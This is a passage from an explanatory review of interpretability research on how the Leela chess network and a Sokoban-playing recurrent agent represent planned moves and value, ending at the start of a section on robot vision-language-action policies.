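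A more revealing experiment would be to withhold one kind of defence from the training games. The games could include mating attacks of this type and bishops moving along diagonals, but never a bishop dropping back to block such a mate. A network that looks ahead should still reject a knight sacrifice that this defence would refute, whereas one that relies on a narrow pattern should play it.

### Representing a good move and scoring it

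Leela may look ahead without estimating how a line will turn out. Every puzzle in Jenner's set has a single winning line, so the best future move is always part of a high-value line. The activations on h4 might represent that the rook will go there, that the line wins, or both. Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing positions where the same first and third moves win a pawn in one case, a queen in another and the game in a third. If the activations represent the line's value, that signal should grow with the size of the gain.

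The trunk contains information about value, as expected from its training. Lin and colleagues found two features in BT4's last layer that follow the network's predicted value, on a scale from −1 to 1. One is active mainly in positions rated above 0.8, and the other in positions rated below −0.8. The prediction was in the expected range 89.9 per cent of the time when the first feature was active, and 83.1 per cent of the time when the second was. Each tends to be active across the whole board, so by itself it does not favour one move over another. The researchers' case studies do not test whether changing these features would change BT4's moves.

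Jenner and colleagues came closest to connecting look-ahead with value when they repeated their interventions and measured the value head's output instead of the policy's. Patching the third move's target square also lowered the predicted chance of winning. Disabling the layer 12 head reduced the log odds of a win by 0.49, about as large an effect as it had on the policy. Leela's estimate of its winning chances therefore depends on information about a future move.

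The researchers had expected this, because the policy and value heads share the same trunk. The one new finding was an attention head in the last layer that was very important to the value output but had not stood out in the policy tests, so the two calculations differ somewhat near the end.

These results show that the value head uses the products of look-ahead, but not that the policy uses an estimate of value. Testing that would require changing the value information in the trunk and observing whether Leela's moves change. The results also can't show whether look-ahead would develop without a value loss. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the strongest chess network of Ruoss and colleagues may also look ahead, because it is similar to Leela in design and strength, but it was trained on Stockfish's evaluations. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained only on best moves would be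 a better subject for the same three tests.

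## When Leela's policy rejects a move its value head prefers

Information about a future move can influence a network's choice without deciding it. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move and its look-ahead appears to work, but its final output ranks another move higher. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, though mostly in its original form, which also receives the seven preceding positions. Because a value loss trained every layer of the trunk, the results are evidence about how a network uses look-ahead and value, but not about whether either develops without value training.

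### Reading a move from every layer

To read Leela's middle layers through its policy head, the researchers had to modify the logit lens, because the network rescales its activations in every layer. Each layer calculates

h′ = Norm(αh + Attention(h))

h″ = Norm(αh′ + FeedForward(h′))

Norm scales the activations on each square to a standard size, then applies learned scales and offsets. α is a constant of about 2.34. Activations taken from layer 6 have not gone through any of the rescaling in layers 7 to 14, which the policy head relies on.

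The researchers therefore sent the activations through the remaining layers but set the output of every later attention and feed-forward module to zero. This keeps the rescaling but stops the later layers from adding information. They also dropped the later offsets from Norm. Keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. A tuned lens would not have suited this study because it learns to reproduce the final output, so it tends to hide disagreements between that output and the middle layers.

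To measure how well each layer's policy plays, the researchers held a tournament in which every policy always chose its most probable move. Each pair played 400 games.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input encoding, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

Playing strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, then rises by almost 1,200 points over the last four layers. The last layer alone adds about 600.

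Training never required the middle layers to produce a policy, so the lens's reading may differ from what the network has computed by then. These ratings therefore don't mean that Leela chooses a move 15 times and repeatedly revises its choice.

### Forgotten puzzles

In a forgotten puzzle, the winning move is the most probable one at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for these. They filtered the puzzles much as in the earlier look-ahead experiments, except that Leela had to miss the first move. It still had to favour each of the solver's later moves when the game reached that point. They also excluded immediate checkmates, which left 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

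Leela solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The researchers' figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures, or about 40 per cent, were forgotten puzzles.

The table gives four examples. The last two columns show the chance of winning according to Leela's value head after each move.

| Winning idea | Highest probability in an earlier layer | Final probability | Final probability of Leela's choice | Win chance after the winning move | Win chance after Leela's choice |
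|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen capture that forces mate | 88.3% | 5.8% | 37.0% | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins the queen | 82.7% | 31.6% | 53.0% | 99.5% | 0.9% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins material | 88.0% | 12.1% | 40.4% | 97.9% | 0.8% |
| Queen sacrifice for mate in two | 62.9% | 36.0% | 36.1% | 99.3% | 0.2% |

In 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3 per cent, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Some of these quiet moves are reasonable. In the puzzle where a rook sacrifice wins material, Stockfish rates the position after Leela's move as almost equal, although the sacrifice is worth about six pawns. In the puzzle with the forced mate, however, Leela retreats its queen and reaches a position that Stockfish rates as lost.

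An earlier layer can also favour the right move for a poor reason. The queen sacrifice for mate in two reached 62.9 per cent after layer 0, which is almost certainly too early for the network to have worked out the mate. At that point, captures together had more than 90 per cent of the probability, and the winning move happened to be a capture. The network had not necessarily solved a puzzle labelled "forgotten", so the researchers also had to check whether look-ahead was involved.

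### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

The researchers repeated the patching, ablation and probing tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. They counted look-ahead as present if this effect was larger than 95 per cent of the effects of patching a random square, which it was in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles they could test. Probes identified the future move's target square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

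The attention head in layer 12 that carries information back from the future move also remained active. In the forced-mate example, setting its one relevant weight to zero reduced the winning move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The network was therefore still using this information in favour of the winning move, but other influences outweighed it. Anyone who decoded the future move and assumed that Leela would play towards it would have predicted the wrong move.

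A further test measured how often the middle layers' preference for the right move depended on look-ahead. It used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the single weight in layer 12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights did so in 9.8 per cent. Removing both the single weight and a similar one in layer 13 displaced it in 44.4 per cent.

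These percentages are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. They are good evidence that look-ahead supports the right move in many forgotten puzzles. In the others, the network may have favoured the move for simpler reasons, such as a general preference for captures and checks.

### The value head before and after the move

On forgotten puzzles, the value head appears to be more accurate than the policy. In 97.0 per cent of them, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chooses.

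But the policy did not have these two ratings when it chose. Leela evaluates only the position it receives in each run, so comparing two moves with the value head means making each move on the board and running the network again on the result. After a sacrifice, the piece is already gone and the win is one step closer, so the position is easier to evaluate. The 97.0 per cent therefore measures what Leela can recognise after a move, not what its activations contained before it.

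Sandmann and colleagues therefore also checked the value head's evaluation of the original puzzle position. The table gives the head's average forecasts for the player who has to find the winning move.

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The two heads broadly agree when given the same input. In forgotten puzzles, the policy doesn't choose the winning move and the value head doesn't predict a win. In the forced-mate example, the value head puts the player's chance of winning at 1.4 per cent before the queen capture and 99.8 per cent after it.

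State value is defined as an average over the policy's moves, which provides a way to check the agreement. The researchers averaged the value head's forecasts after every legal move, weighting each by the probability Leela's policy gave that move. For forgotten puzzles, this produced an average winning chance of 23.0 per cent, close to the direct forecast of 21.6 per cent. More than half of the 23.0 came from the correct move, which had an average probability of 16.9 per cent and usually led to a position that the value head rated highly. For solved puzzles, the weighted average was 70.4 per cent and the direct forecast was 63.0 per cent.

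The value head's forecast thus roughly matches the value of Leela's own policy, including its mistakes, and both heads seem to miss the same wins. This is a little surprising because the value head learned from games in which a search chose the moves. A search finds the winning move in nearly all of these puzzles, so an accurate forecast of such games would be much higher than 21.6 per cent.

The policy and value heads could agree because the policy relies on the trunk's value information, because the value head relies on information about likely moves, or because both heads depend on the same incomplete analysis of the position. Agreement alone can't distinguish these explanations, but it does suggest that representing a future move is separate from evaluating it as winning. The network can carry information about the rook's or queen's next destination to the first move's square without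 its value output reflecting that the line succeeds.

Applying the value head to earlier layers would help clarify this. If its forecast were high after layer 12 and fell in the last two layers, Leela would have evaluated the line as a win and then lost that evaluation along with the right move. If the forecast stayed low throughout, the middle layers would probably have favoured the right move without evaluating the line as a win.

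### A late preference for safety

To find out what changes in the late layers, the researchers measured how each layer's policy would affect certain features of the board. They used terms from the handcrafted evaluation in the 2016 version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats against pieces. For each feature c, they calculated

preference = Σ π(m) × (c after move m − c now)

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m. For example, if a policy gives 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 10, its preference is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

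Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network against this tendency. They used backpropagation to find the direction in the activations that would most increase each preference, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and added or subtracted it on all 64 squares. The most effective edit, at layer 13, reduced the network's preference for countering the opponent's threats.

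| Puzzles | Result of steering |
|---|---|
| General set of 10,000 | Solved share rose from 88.6% to 92.5% |
| Previously unsolved, general set | 519 gained |
| Previously solved, general set | 129 lost |
| Forgotten puzzles in the main dataset | 71.7% recovered |

The researchers chose the edit using the general set, then tested it on the forgotten puzzles after removing the 53 that appeared in both sets, so the 71.7 per cent did not come from tuning the edit to the puzzles used to test it. Random directions did much worse.

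The edit may do more than stop the last layer from rejecting a solution. With it, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had previously solved. Puzzle solutions are unusually aggressive, so any change that makes Leela play more aggressively should help it find some of them, though the 129 losses show that more aggression is not always better.

The researchers tested whether their steering directions simply promoted captures, checks or sacrifices. Features that distinguished these moves more clearly tended to steer better, but three of the four safety-related features, including opponent threats, steered better than this trend predicted. Making Leela more aggressive at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set, but about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the last layer. The early edit seems to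 have worked mainly by weakening the late change in preference.

None of these edits directly changes an estimate of winning chances. King safety and threats are factors in an evaluation, and the steering directions come from their effect on the policy's output, not from a probe for value. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that the policy uses the value information in the trunk or that Leela stores "safety" as a single quantity.

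### Whether training asked for the safe move

Leela learns to match the results of a search, so its final layer might have matched its training target even when it got the puzzle wrong. To check, the researchers ran the search from Leela's training procedure on each forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. The resulting targets gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1 per cent and ranked it first in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles.

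Layer 13's policy was closer to this target than the final policy in 77.5 per cent of forgotten puzzles. Some advantage for layer 13 is expected because the researchers selected puzzles that the final policy fails. Among solved puzzles, which they selected because the final policy succeeds, layer 13 was closer in only 7.3 per cent. The target itself favours the solution, which is the stronger result. Training would have rewarded the right move if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. A preference for safety that works well in ordinary games apparently carries over to positions where it fails.

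Skipping the last layer would make Leela much weaker over whole games. Layer 13's policy picks the correct move in 43.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles, but in only 76.7 per cent of the puzzles that the full network solves.

Search corrects most of the errors without removing anything. Leela found the correct move in 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles when it could evaluate only eight positions, and in 97.8 per cent when it could evaluate 800. The search runs the network on the position after the sacrifice, which the value head usually rates correctly as winning. In most of the 49 puzzles where the training search failed, the value head wrongly rated that position as losing.

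### Contradictions on the same input

Two heads that share a trunk can also disagree about the same position. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained small AlphaZero networks on noughts and crosses and two other solved games. In noughts and crosses, they could compare the value head's predictions with the true result of every legal position. The program played perfectly with search, but its value head made large errors, especially in positions that were rare or absent in training. In some positions, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head confidently predicted a loss.

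AlphaZero's loss allows the policy head to reject a move the value head prefers, because it has no term that requires the two heads to agree. The heads can combine the trunk's information differently and generalise differently to unfamiliar positions.

Grupen and colleagues measured the disagreement by converting the values of the positions after each move into move probabilities, then calculating how far the policy's probabilities diverged from them. This measure can overstate the conflict. If one move wins, with a value of 1, and four lose, with a value of −1, their formula gives the winning move a probability of only 0.65. A policy that always plays that move therefore shows a divergence of 0.43, although both heads prefer it. Sometimes letting the value head choose the moves during training, combined with extra training on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped boards, reduced the measured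 disagreement by up to 76 per cent.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran their patching, ablation and steering experiments only on the main one. They did not identify which components produce the preference for safe play. They expect that similar conflicts could arise in models deployed without search, where nothing would correct the final output, but they did not test a policy-only network.

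## A Sokoban agent that plans and weighs its plans

Leela processes rival lines of play in one forward pass, but it may compare them only at its output. Researchers have traced a comparison between plans in much more detail in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. This network also has a value head, and a value loss trained every layer described below. Unlike Leela, it never learned from the results of a search. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, so any planning inside it had to develop through trial and error.

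### Extra steps before the first move

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels researchers usually use have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off and earns 10 for completing the level. It also loses a fraction of a point on every step, which rewards quick solutions.

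In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent, known as DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM). A ConvLSTM is a network layer whose memory is laid out like the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square. The most studied version has three of these layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move. Most connections join a square only to its immediate neighbours, so detailed information spreads about one square at a time. The memory persists between moves, so the network can continue an unfinished calculation.

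After the last tick, the final layer's output goes to a set of units that feed both a policy head and a value head. The agent learns by an actor-critic method, and the gradients from both heads pass back through the whole network.

Guez and his co-authors judged planning by an agent's behaviour. Their best agents solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. They then made trained DRC agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, which gave the network more time to compute before the board changed. This raised the solve rate by about 5 per cent. A similar network whose memory was not shaped like the board did not improve. The DRC agents were evidently still working something out when they would normally have started to move, but the experiment could not show what they were computing.

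### Reading future moves from single squares

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They obtained the correct answers by letting the agent play to the end of the level. For each square, a probe read only the 32 activations that one layer stored there.

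These probes did far better than probes that read the same square of the original board. When the researchers added the eight surrounding squares to the input, the board probes improved considerably but the network probes barely changed, so the network had apparently already collected the relevant information from elsewhere and stored it on the probed square. An untrained network would have been a stricter baseline, since it also mixes information from neighbouring squares. But the probes became more accurate as training went on, which suggests that the network learned to store this information.

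In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on their own DRC agent, which has 1.29 million parameters. They used hard levels that an agent can't solve by greedily pushing boxes onto targets. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. In the chess network, by comparison, signs of look-ahead had nearly disappeared by the seventh move.

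The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over successive ticks. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at once. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 additional ticks. The board did not change during this time, so the network was revising its plan without new information.

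Some of the network's plan revisions looked like evaluation. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor along the shortest route to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the network switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, it planned to send two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

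These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, and they don't show why the network revised its plans. It may have predicted that the first plan would fail, or it may have learned to avoid narrow corridors like this one. Its planning wasn't tied to the agent's immediate situation, because it also planned routes on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent, although it sometimes discarded those routes many steps later.

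### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 25 with a short and a long route for a box. They mirrored and rotated these to make 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally took the short route.

The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route. They also added its vector for the move that led along the long route to the activations on the square where that route began. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using the weights of randomly initialised probes.

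| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random probes. The evidence is therefore weakest for box routes in the first layer. In the third layer, the large difference from random edits for both kinds of route is good evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes read. After a successful edit, the probes also showed a new plan that followed the long route, so the edit changed more than the agent's next step.

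Taufeeque and colleagues tested single moves in hard levels instead of whole routes in simple ones. They edited the activations on a box's square so that their probe read a different direction of movement, then checked whether the agent pushed the box that way. On average, it did in 49.3 per cent of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent on a more lenient measure, which required an edit to work for at least one of the three other directions without trapping the box. Edits to the agent's own planned movements succeeded in only 7.1 per cent of cases on average and 20.7 per cent on the lenient measure.

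The difference suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes and derives the agent's movements from that plan. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better one. The network may reject bad plans, but Taufeeque and his co-authors offer a simpler explanation. They had changed the plan on only one square, so the activations on other squares still contradicted the edit.

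### A forecast with no plan attached

The same agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, mostly in the first few steps. In hard levels, the agent's plan was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments outside one, and it then improved faster than usual. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps of a level removed about three quarters of the early cycles.

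The agent seems to have learned to delay when its plan is poor. This might depend on an internal estimate of the plan's quality, but it could also happen without one if the network sends no strong signal to push a box until a route is nearly complete. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did little better than always predicting yes.

The researchers then looked for value directly by training probes to predict the value head's output. Probes that read a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variance in that output, as expected, because the value loss trained these layers to supply it. Probes that read one square at a time explained between 41.0 and 79.2 per cent. The researchers hoped that the single-square probes would give a separate value for each planned route, but saw no such pattern.

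For this reason, they concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the agent did not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. But their probes could only find a value expressed in the units of the value head, and would miss any other quantity a network might use to compare two routes.

### How the network draws a route

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found such a quantity by examining the same network's individual channels and weights. They inspected all 96 channels, labelled 75 and classified 59 as path channels, which together hold the planned routes. Of these 59, 29 combine several directions, 20 describe box movements in a single direction and 10 describe the agent's movements. A box-right channel, for example, is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right.

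Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term path channels cover later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The short-term channels store the direction of the first push, and the long-term channels store the direction of the second. After the first push, the second direction moves into the short-term channels.

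A route begins when the weights that read the board detect a box or a target and activate a few nearby squares. Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then lengthen the route. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square. If the box-right channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right. A backward kernel activates it on the square to the left, so a route can also grow from the target towards the box.

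Most extensions continue in a straight line. Weaker kernels produce turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Targets, boxes and walls contribute negative activation that normally stops a route from running through them. The kernels therefore contain a rough, learned model of how boxes move.

The network turns the finished route into an action. Channels for the agent's movement copy the box's route, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand, and extend a path from the agent to the box. Another group of channels picks out the direction planned for the agent's current square, and a final group copies that direction across the board for the output layers to use. Editing these last two groups changed the agent's next action as intended about 99 per cent of the time.

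### Two equally good routes

The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At an early tick of the first step, parts of both routes are already visible. The box-down and box-right channels have similar strengths on the box's square, so the network has not yet chosen a direction. The extension kernels then lengthen both routes from each end.

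Meanwhile, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on each square. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, each round doubles a direction's strength and subtracts the strength of its rival. If down starts at 0.52 and right at 0.50, they change as follows:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
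| Down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The gap triples each round, so a tiny initial difference soon becomes decisive. The real network's weights are slightly stronger for down than for right, which breaks the tie. By about the end of the second step, the down-then-right route dominates and the other fades.

To check this explanation, the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. The choice between them therefore happens inside the recurrent layers, before the policy head computes action probabilities. The chess experiments could not establish this for Leela. The Sokoban network holds two routes at once and uses their relative strength to eliminate one, so it searches rather than just looking ahead along a single line.

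### Giving up on a dead end

The extension kernels also remove routes. If a route runs into a wall, the wall can produce strong negative activation at the blocked end. The kernels then pass this negative activation back along the route, square by square, just as they pass positive activation when a route grows.

The researchers followed this process on a 20-by-20 board, replacing the output layers, which only fit the original board size, with a small probe. The network extended a route backward from the target to a junction, where the route could continue straight up or turn. The route continued up because the kernels for straight lines are stronger, then turned at one wall and ended at another. Negative activation spread back to the junction and weakened this route. The alternative became active and eventually connected with the box.

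When the researchers made the negative activation at the wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall instead of backtracking. They made the same change in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. This prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The lower figure is partly expected, because negative activation in short-term channels also comes from competition between directions.

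This gives a more definite account of the revisions that Bush and colleagues observed. A network can abandon a blocked route without forecasting how the whole level will end, because a local signal from the obstacle is enough. It is less clear whether the same mechanism explains the corridor example, where the agent would have blocked its own way and no wall was in the route. The researchers suspect that some of the channels they could not label contain rules of thumb for difficult levels.

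### How much depends on the path channels

To measure how important the stored plan is, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the long-term memory in selected channels. They replaced each channel's activations with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with a blank memory. This preserved what a channel could compute in one step but removed anything it had accumulated over several steps.

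| Channels without long-term memory | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection shows that the number of channels the researchers disrupted does not fully explain the difference. The path channels hold most of the memory the agent needs, although the other channels evidently hold some of it.

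The researchers also edited the box-movement channels directly, which changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases. The 2024 probes achieved a similar 82.5 per cent on the lenient measure, and the margins of error, about two percentage points either way, overlap. The improvement was much larger for the agent's own movements, from 20.7 per cent with the probes to 53.2 per cent with the channels. The stronger reason to prefer the channels is that, while a probe can find a direction that predicts the next push, the channels also help explain how the network constructed the route and why a rival route disappeared.

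The explanation is incomplete. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another, then returns to the first, and the researchers can't explain when it switches. A small change to an obstacle or to the agent's starting position can also alter which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

### Is a route's strength its value?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations of the path channels work like a value function. Each activation corresponds to a square and a direction of movement, so it most closely resembles an action value. They also present the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal search, so it matters what these activations measure.

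The way the network uses these activation strengths supports comparing them to value estimates. A wall at one end of a route weakens the activations for squares at the other end, much as a search program passes a bad result back to the move that led to it. Contributions from boxes, targets and obstacles add up on a single scale, and the direction with the highest total suppresses the others. Raising a direction's activation also makes the agent more likely to take that direction. This is stronger evidence than reading a value with a probe, because the researchers have shown how the strengths determine which direction the agent chooses.

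But the path strengths, unlike action values, don't include the cost of each step. The researchers showed this with a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 7 or 13 squares. If this were the last box, the short route would earn 11 − 0.7 = 10.3 points and the long one 11 − 1.3 = 9.7, ignoring discounting and any walking between pushes, so a correct action value would favour the short route.

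The researchers started the network with both routes partly drawn in its memory, each two squares short of the target. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activation and suppressed the shorter one. When they left a gap of three squares in the long route and two in the short one, the short route won. The outcome depended on how soon and how strongly each route connected, not on its total length.

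In ordinary play, the agent still tends to choose short routes. The kernels extend all routes at about the same speed, so a shorter one usually connects first and then suppresses the others. The agent thus behaves as if it counted a penalty for each step, although the path channels do not represent that penalty. This works because every step carries the same penalty. If crossing some squares carried a larger one, the first route to connect could easily be the wrong one.

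The strengths also differ from action values in the level with two equally good routes. The routes' action values should stay equal, but the winner-takes-all mechanism weakens one route until it disappears. By then, the strengths resemble the output of a policy more than a set of action values, because they no longer show that the losing direction was just as good.

A route's strength also provides little information about the level as a whole. The network plans for each box separately, so one box could have a strong route while another is trapped in a corner. The state value would then be low, because the agent could no longer earn the 10 points for finishing. Researchers could test this by comparing two levels that differ only in whether a distant box is trapped. If the other box's route were equally strong in both levels, its strength could not be an estimate of expected reward.

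On large boards, a route's activation fades as the route grows. This seems to be a flaw in the calculation, though it might look like discounting. The network trained on small boards, and its plans on much larger ones fade before they connect. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 kept the routes active for longer and let the network solve some levels it had previously failed.

The strengths are therefore evaluations in a limited sense. They rank routes by how well they connect, and the network acts on the ranking, but they do not estimate how much reward will follow. The paper's first title included the phrase "a transition model and value function". Its later title, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, names the mechanisms and does not mention a value function.

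### Where the value head may get its forecast

The value head must account for the step penalty, because its training target includes it. Taufeeque and colleagues conjecture that it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. That would make sense, because the number of squares still to cross almost determines the value. Ignoring discounting, an agent with one box left and 20 steps to go can expect 11 − 2 = 9 points, while one with 40 steps to go can expect 11 − 4 = 7.

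The earlier value probes fit this idea. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged each channel over the whole board, which removed information about position, and a probe on these averages still explained 95.2 to 99.5 per cent of the variance in the value head's output. Such averages are enough to count active squares. They would also reflect other predictors of reward, such as the number of boxes not yet on targets, so the result doesn't establish that the network estimates value by counting squares. A more direct test would add squares to a planned route, or delete some, and check whether the value estimate changed by the corresponding step penalties.

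If the conjecture is right, the network contains two different value-like signals. One is the strength of a route, which helps determine the action but does not predict reward. The other is the number of squares in the plan, which predicts reward but does not seem to affect which route the network chooses. A probe trained on the value head's output would detect the number of squares but not the route strength, which is roughly what happened in 2024.

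### What the value loss contributed

The value loss may have helped create the path channels. To predict the remaining reward, the network has to estimate how many steps are left, and the obvious way to do that in Sokoban is to work out a solution. Training on value therefore encourages planning even in positions where the next move is easy. It also provides a training signal at every step, whereas the reward for finishing a level is rare early in training.

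On the other hand, the policy also needs a plan, because a push that looks good now can make the level unsolvable much later. The path channels lead directly to the channels that select the next action, so they were clearly useful for the policy objective. The strengths also don't include the step cost that the value loss trains the network to predict. This suggests, but only weakly, that the policy objective shaped them more, since the value head could still calculate the cost by counting squares, whatever their strength.

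The other networks researchers have probed do not resolve the question. Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes could also read long-range box movements from a ResNet, an ordinary layered network that keeps no memory between moves. Its plans improved from layer to layer within a single forward pass. This suggests that plan representations do not require the DRC design, but the ResNet's policy and value heads shared their earlier layers, as the DRC's did.

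Researchers could retrain the DRC agent with the value gradient blocked before it reaches the recurrent layers, then look for path channels again. Guez and colleagues have already trained DRC networks without reinforcement learning, in a side experiment where the networks learned only to imitate an expert Sokoban player. They reported how well the networks predicted the expert's moves on new levels, but did not examine whether the networks drew or compared routes.

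## Signals of success and failure inside robot policies

Nobody has examined whether a Sokoban network trained only to imitate forms plans. But researchers have studied the internals of many vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies trained mainly by imitation. Several groups have used a VLA's activations to predict, with varying accuracy, whether an attempt at a task will fail. Showing that the policy itself makes this prediction is much harder.

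### Learning from demonstrations

A VLA usually begins as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. From the camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions at each moment, it learns to output the action that came next in the recording. Many VLAs output a chunk of several actions, and the robot carries out the first few before the model receives new camera images.

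OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, turns each action into tokens and predicts them as a language model predicts words. Pi0 and its successor Pi0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use flow matching. Training mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε to give a_t = (1 − t)ε + ta. The network v learns which way to push the mixture to recover the action, given the observation o:

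loss = ‖v(o, a_t, t) − (a − ε)‖²

Neither method has a term for reward or value. Zhang and colleagues confirm this for OpenVLA, Pi0, Pi0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, all of which are policy-only networks. Most of the probes and detectors described below learn from outcomes, but none of them changes the policy's weights.

Engineers often fine-tune these policies only on successful demonstrations. A network can learn from such data how a task normally unfolds, but the data contain few examples of how attempts that will fail differ from those likely to succeed. Imitation therefore does little to directly train the network to estimate its chance of success, although it may have learned what accidents look like from earlier training on internet images.

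### Reading success from frozen activations

Zhang and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks such as pushing a plate and opening a drawer. They collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts, which gave them 311,719 separate moments. In a successful attempt of T steps, they labelled step t with

v_t = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

and they labelled every step of a failed attempt 0. In a success lasting 150 steps, the label rises from 0.22 to 1. It therefore depends on how soon the robot will finish as well as on whether it will.

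The researchers fitted linear probes to these labels and tested them separately on new attempts at familiar tasks and on tasks left out of the probes' training. The table gives R² for each model's best layer. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average label scores 0.

| Source of the features | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
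| SmolVLA | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 (image encoder) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text encoder) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's joint and gripper readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
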